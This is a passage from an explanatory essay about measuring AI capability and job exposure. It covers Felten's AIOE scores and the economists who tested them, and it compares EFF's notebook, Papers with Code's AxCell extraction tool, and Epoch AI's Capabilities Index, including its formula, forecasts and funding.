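The choice of categories evidently makes little difference to the overall AIOE ranking. Felten and colleagues tried other sets of applications and got largely similar scores, because all ten applications relate most strongly to mental and sensory abilities. In 2023 they published a version for language models such as ChatGPT, based on language modelling alone, and its correlation with the original was 0.979. This consistency makes the AIOE more robust, but it also means that EFF's list contributes little to the result compared with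 O*NET's job descriptions and the survey answers.

An individual occupation's rank can still change a lot between versions. Telemarketers were the second-least affected occupation in the 2017 draft and the most affected in the 2023 version. Language models had improved greatly in between, but some of the difference comes from the method. The early scores were higher for jobs that need many abilities, and language modelling had one of the lowest slopes.

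In the main text of their 2021 paper, Felten and colleagues wrote that EFF "collects and maintains" statistics on AI progress, and mentioned only in a footnote that there had been less activity since 2017. In the 2023 version, they still described EFF as maintaining the data, six years after the last updates that EFF acknowledges.

### What economists found

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the scores. They compared the earlier measure, which included progress, with two measures that other researchers had built without EFF's data. They used nearly every job vacancy posted online in the United States in 2007 and from 2010 to 2018. They left out industries that mainly supply AI to others, calculated each remaining workplace's exposure from the mix of occupations it was hiring for in 2010–2012, and then looked at what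 the workplaces advertised for later.

Workplaces with higher exposure later posted more vacancies for AI specialists. A difference of one standard deviation in exposure, about the gap between finance and mining, was associated with 15 percent more of these vacancies. The same workplaces cut back on other hiring, mostly between 2014 and 2018, when AI vacancies were surging. The drop in other hiring appeared in every version of the analysis that used the Felten measure and in most versions that used one of the alternatives, but not with the other. Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect on total employment or wages in the more exposed occupations and industries, and concluded that AI was still too small a part of the US labour market to affect them.

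Georgieff and Hyee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, extended the progress-based measure to 23 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and found no clear overall link between exposure and employment growth. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, chose the AIOE from several exposure measures to look for signs of upheaval in the American job market.

By then the main weakness of the AIOE was its age. The entry *Felten et al. (2021)* in Empirical Economics of AI, an online catalogue of such datasets, classes it as a "one-time static snapshot" covering 2018 to 2020. A study that uses these scores to follow workers from 2022 to 2025 can compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, but it cannot show whether a job became more exposed during those years. Engberg, Lodefalk and colleagues tried to fix this with a dynamic index, adding newer benchmarks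 to the record of progress so that an occupation's score can change as AI systems improve. In effect they restored the part of the calculation that Felten and colleagues had removed, which required someone to resume the data collection that EFF had stopped.

Even an up-to-date exposure score is a poor guide to job losses. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites a prominent attempt to measure which jobs could move abroad. That attempt classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, yet most of them still had healthy employment growth a decade later. The AIOE can also be misread as a forecast of job losses, although Felten and colleagues stressed repeatedly that it does not measure how easily AI could replace a worker.

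### Use in forecasts

The economists' work came closest to forecasting in the 2017 draft, where Felten and colleagues simulated a future advance in one category of AI at a time. Telemarketers were the least affected occupation when the advance was in image recognition or video games, but they were not among the ten least affected when it was in speech recognition. These simulations show who would be affected if a certain kind of AI improved, but not when the improvement would come or how likely it is, which is what a forecaster would want from the notebook's graphs. The best-documented use of the graphs for forecasting remains EFF's own evidence to the House of Lords.

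## How Papers with Code and Epoch AI compare

Two later projects also collected benchmark results. Papers with Code was a public website where volunteers edited tables of results. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, launched its Benchmarking Hub in November 2024, according to the group's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025).

| | EFF's notebook | Papers with Code | Epoch AI |
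|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Scores from many fields of AI | Scores from many fields, with links to papers and code | Scores of general-purpose AI models |
| Who enters results | Two authors and a few contributors | Volunteers, with help from software | Epoch AI |
| Who runs the tests | Mostly the researchers who built each system | Mostly the researchers who built each system | Epoch AI for some benchmarks, outside groups and AI developers for the rest |
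| How benchmarks combine | A count of solved metrics | They stay separate | One capability score per model |
| Who pays | Open Philanthropy | Facebook, later Meta | Mainly Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasts | Readers extend the graphs themselves | Readers extend the tables themselves | A published trend with a margin of error |

### Public editing and AxCell

Papers with Code's extraction software had a separate scraper for each of six outside collections. One scraper converted EFF's results into a common format, which resembled the notebook's: a task could have subtasks and datasets, and each dataset had a table of results. Unlike an entry in the notebook, a row could hold several scores for the same system. Rows could also link to the system's code, but they had no field for training time or hardware.

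On Papers with Code, volunteers labelled the results in a paper and other users reviewed the entries. Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020) put the number of machine learning papers on arXiv in 2019 at more than 33,000, after growth of around 50 percent a year since 2015, in *AXCELL*. Their team, which included the site's creators, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor, who by then worked at Facebook, thought manual entry was slow and prone to errors, so it built AxCell, a program that extracts results from papers.

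AxCell picked out the tables that contained results and labelled the cells that named a dataset, a metric or a system. It then searched the caption, abstract and main text for clues about which benchmark each number belonged to. It dropped uncertain matches and kept only the paper's best score on each benchmark. A complete record gave the task, dataset, metric and score, such as image classification, ImageNet, top-1 accuracy and 84.4 percent.

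To test AxCell, Kardas and colleagues calculated its precision $P$, the percentage of extracted records that were correct, and its recall $R$, the percentage of true records that it found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

AxCell had a precision of 27.4 and a recall of 24.4, for an F1 of 25.8. The best earlier method had a precision of 6.8 and a recall of 8.4, for an F1 of 7.5. These are "micro" scores, calculated after pooling all the records, so benchmarks with many results count for more. Part of the gap may come from the input. AxCell read the source files used to typeset papers, while the earlier method had to work from PDFs, and Kardas and colleagues acknowledged that the two were not fully comparable.

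Even with this advantage, almost three quarters of AxCell's records were wrong. On a larger collection from Papers with Code, its F1 was 28.7, or 56.1 if the score itself didn't have to be right. The site therefore used AxCell to help people enter results. When a person pointed to a number in a table, the software suggested five benchmarks it might belong to. In a test on hand-labelled tables, the five suggestions included the right benchmark 81 percent of the time for speech recognition and 97 percent for labelling every part of an image. People still had to check the results, but they no longer had to search through thousands of benchmarks.

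### Closure and revival

Meta, formerly Facebook, closed Papers with Code in July 2025. The old address then led to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The tables that the extraction software collected are still on GitHub under a licence that allows reuse. Public editing had given Papers with Code many more contributors than the notebook had, but they could not keep the website open because Meta owned it.

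In 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, launched a new version at a different address. AI agents read the papers and generate the tables, and Rogge verifies the results himself. He started with well-known papers he already knew were state of the art. Current models read papers much better than AxCell did, so extracting the numbers is probably no longer the hard part. But at its launch the new site relied on one person to check the results, a risk the notebook had also faced. An agent that copies a score correctly also can't tell whether the researchers ran the test the same way their rivals did.

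### Which tests Epoch AI runs

Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself. Its Capabilities Index combines 59 benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch runs 13 of them, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards and for the remaining 14, mostly older ones, from AI developers' reports.

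Benchmark scores depend on the test procedure as well as the model, and the scores developers report can differ greatly from Epoch AI's. Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch got an average of 55 percent over 16 runs. Epoch believes the gap comes from different test settings, which developers often don't publish. On the same benchmark, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, because it got no points for answers that weren't in the required format.

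Epoch uses consistent settings for its own tests and publishes full logs for most of them. For the other 46 benchmarks, it relies on results from whoever ran the test, as the notebook did.

### How the Capabilities Index works

Even perfectly consistent scores become less useful when a benchmark is saturated, meaning the top scores are too close to the ceiling to separate systems. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023. Since 2024 the best models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent. They can't legitimately score much higher, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

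Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with saturation by linking benchmarks of different difficulty. They assumed that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The Capabilities Index uses the same formula for the expected score:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

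A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The formula also works in reverse, and this is what links the benchmarks. If a model's score is $p$, its capability is

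$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose model A was tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72 percent. Its capability is 145.4 + 0.944/0.21, or about 150. Model B was tested only on WeirdML and scored 39 percent, so its capability is 145.4 − 0.447/0.08, or about 140. The models are about ten points apart, although they have no test in common. Now suppose someone releases a harder benchmark with a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 27 percent on it. The new benchmark's difficulty must be about 160, and any later model tested on it can be placed on the same scale.

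In practice nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, and a model's results on different benchmarks rarely agree this well. Epoch's software estimates all the values together, choosing those that best fit all the scores. This only works if enough models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near 0 or 100 percent are weak evidence of how capable it is. The software also calculates a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

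Epoch AI first adjusts the raw scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also adjusts for known errors in a benchmark. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43 percent of the problems in the three easier tiers had errors, so a perfect model could score only 57 percent on those tiers, and Epoch treats 57 percent as full marks.

Near the top of a benchmark, the formula is almost identical to Constantin's −log *e* scale. It also spreads out low scores, where the first few correct answers on a very hard benchmark can be a sign of real progress.

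### What the index predicts

Epoch AI published its latest trend estimate on September 1, 2026. It fitted one straight line to the record-setting models released before or alongside the first reasoning models, and another to the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first group improved by 6 points a year, and the second, which starts in September 2024, improved by 14.

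The second line reaches 170 points on January 1, 2027. Epoch gives a 90 percent interval of 166 to 176 for a new record-setting model at that date. This forecast is a clear advance on the line Brundage drew by eye for Atari.

Two weeks later, on September 16, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page that lists one researcher's work. The trend line was at almost exactly 166 that week. This early match is weak evidence because it is only one result, and the interval was about nine points wide, so a model well off the line would also have counted as a success.

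The choice of line matters more for longer forecasts. Ho and colleagues extended a single trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028. Going by their scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, that is about 13 points a year on the current scale. They converted the result into a time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. Their forecast for 2028 was 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

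Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve as forecasting tools in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted each one to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. A fit with two separate lines did best overall on three of the four measures, including the index and METR's time horizon. Several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The curves give similar forecasts over six months but very different ones over five years.

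### What a point is worth

Epoch AI says that a score on the index is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. It also claims that the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

The claim that progress has sped up is hard to defend because it depends on the distances between models, and those distances come from the assumed curve. On any one benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 50 to 73 percent as equal to a rise from 73 to 88 percent. A slightly different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and put the models in nearly the same order, but it would space them differently, so the order is much more reliable than the distances.

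How fast progress appears depends heavily on the unit. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the same models that improve by a steady 14 points a year on the index also increase their time horizon roughly sevenfold every year. As with the ImageNet error rates, the data can't establish which description is right. A forecaster who cares about long software projects has a reason to prefer the time horizon, but there is no similar reason to prefer index points.

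A single score also depends on which benchmarks go into it. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, and had the highest score ever on the mathematics benchmarks. But Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Including more software benchmarks could easily have changed the overall order.

The same problem affects the trend. If researchers add many new mathematics and programming benchmarks just as developers are training their models on those subjects, the index may rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI's own evidence is consistent with this. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers, and Epoch AI warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but its data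 covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could have missed a change.

Epoch AI acknowledges most of these limits. Ho and colleagues wrote that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, but they used one for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI also accepts that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks and may report only flattering scores. It hopes that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce selective reporting, since these publish results whether they are good or bad.

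The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may matter most for the policy questions that interested EFF. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member discussed GDPval, an expensive benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. By early 2026 the best models had matched human experts on it, but the effect on the economy was still small. The staff member attributed this to benchmarks needing tidy tasks with answers that are quick to grade, when most jobs are messier.

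### Who pays

Epoch AI has far more money than the notebook had. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than 100 times what Open Philanthropy gave EFF in 2016. Coefficient Giving's listed grants since June 2022 add up to about $47.8 million. They pay for all of Epoch's research, including its work on data centres and computing power, so the share spent on benchmarks is unknown. Epoch has other donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it still depends heavily on the funder that supported the notebook.

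Some of Epoch AI's money comes from companies whose models it tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, and Epoch has also done paid work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind funded the paper by Ho and colleagues, two of whom worked there. The index is Epoch's own product, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and its code is public. Epoch AI says it prefers partners who leave it full editorial control. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Outsiders can rerun the index calculation, which is a safeguard, but they can't easily repeat tests whose questions are secret.

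### Which of the notebook's weaknesses remain

While it lasted, Papers with Code solved the shortage of contributors, and its format could handle results with more than one score, but it didn't solve the problem of inconsistent tests. Epoch made the most progress on that problem, and it also found a better way to combine benchmarks than counting them. Fifty-eight Atari games can't dominate its index just because they are separate entries, although a large group of similar benchmarks can still skew the scale towards one kind of skill.

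The method needs systems that can be scored on several different tests, so it could not have fixed the notebook's totals. Most systems in 2017 did one kind of task. AlexNet classified photographs and DCN+ answered reading questions, so there was no way to tell which benchmark was harder. A common scale became possible only with general-purpose models. The index starts in 2023 and leaves out specialised systems for jobs like speech recognition, which the notebook and Papers with Code both covered.

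Epoch has partly filled the notebook's largest gap, the resources used in training. By combining capability scores with data on computing power, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The index still doesn't account for the resources used to produce an answer, because Epoch takes each model's best score across different settings, including reasoning time. The index also measures only capability, so it can't show whether anyone has made progress on the safety problems that the notebook listed without scores.
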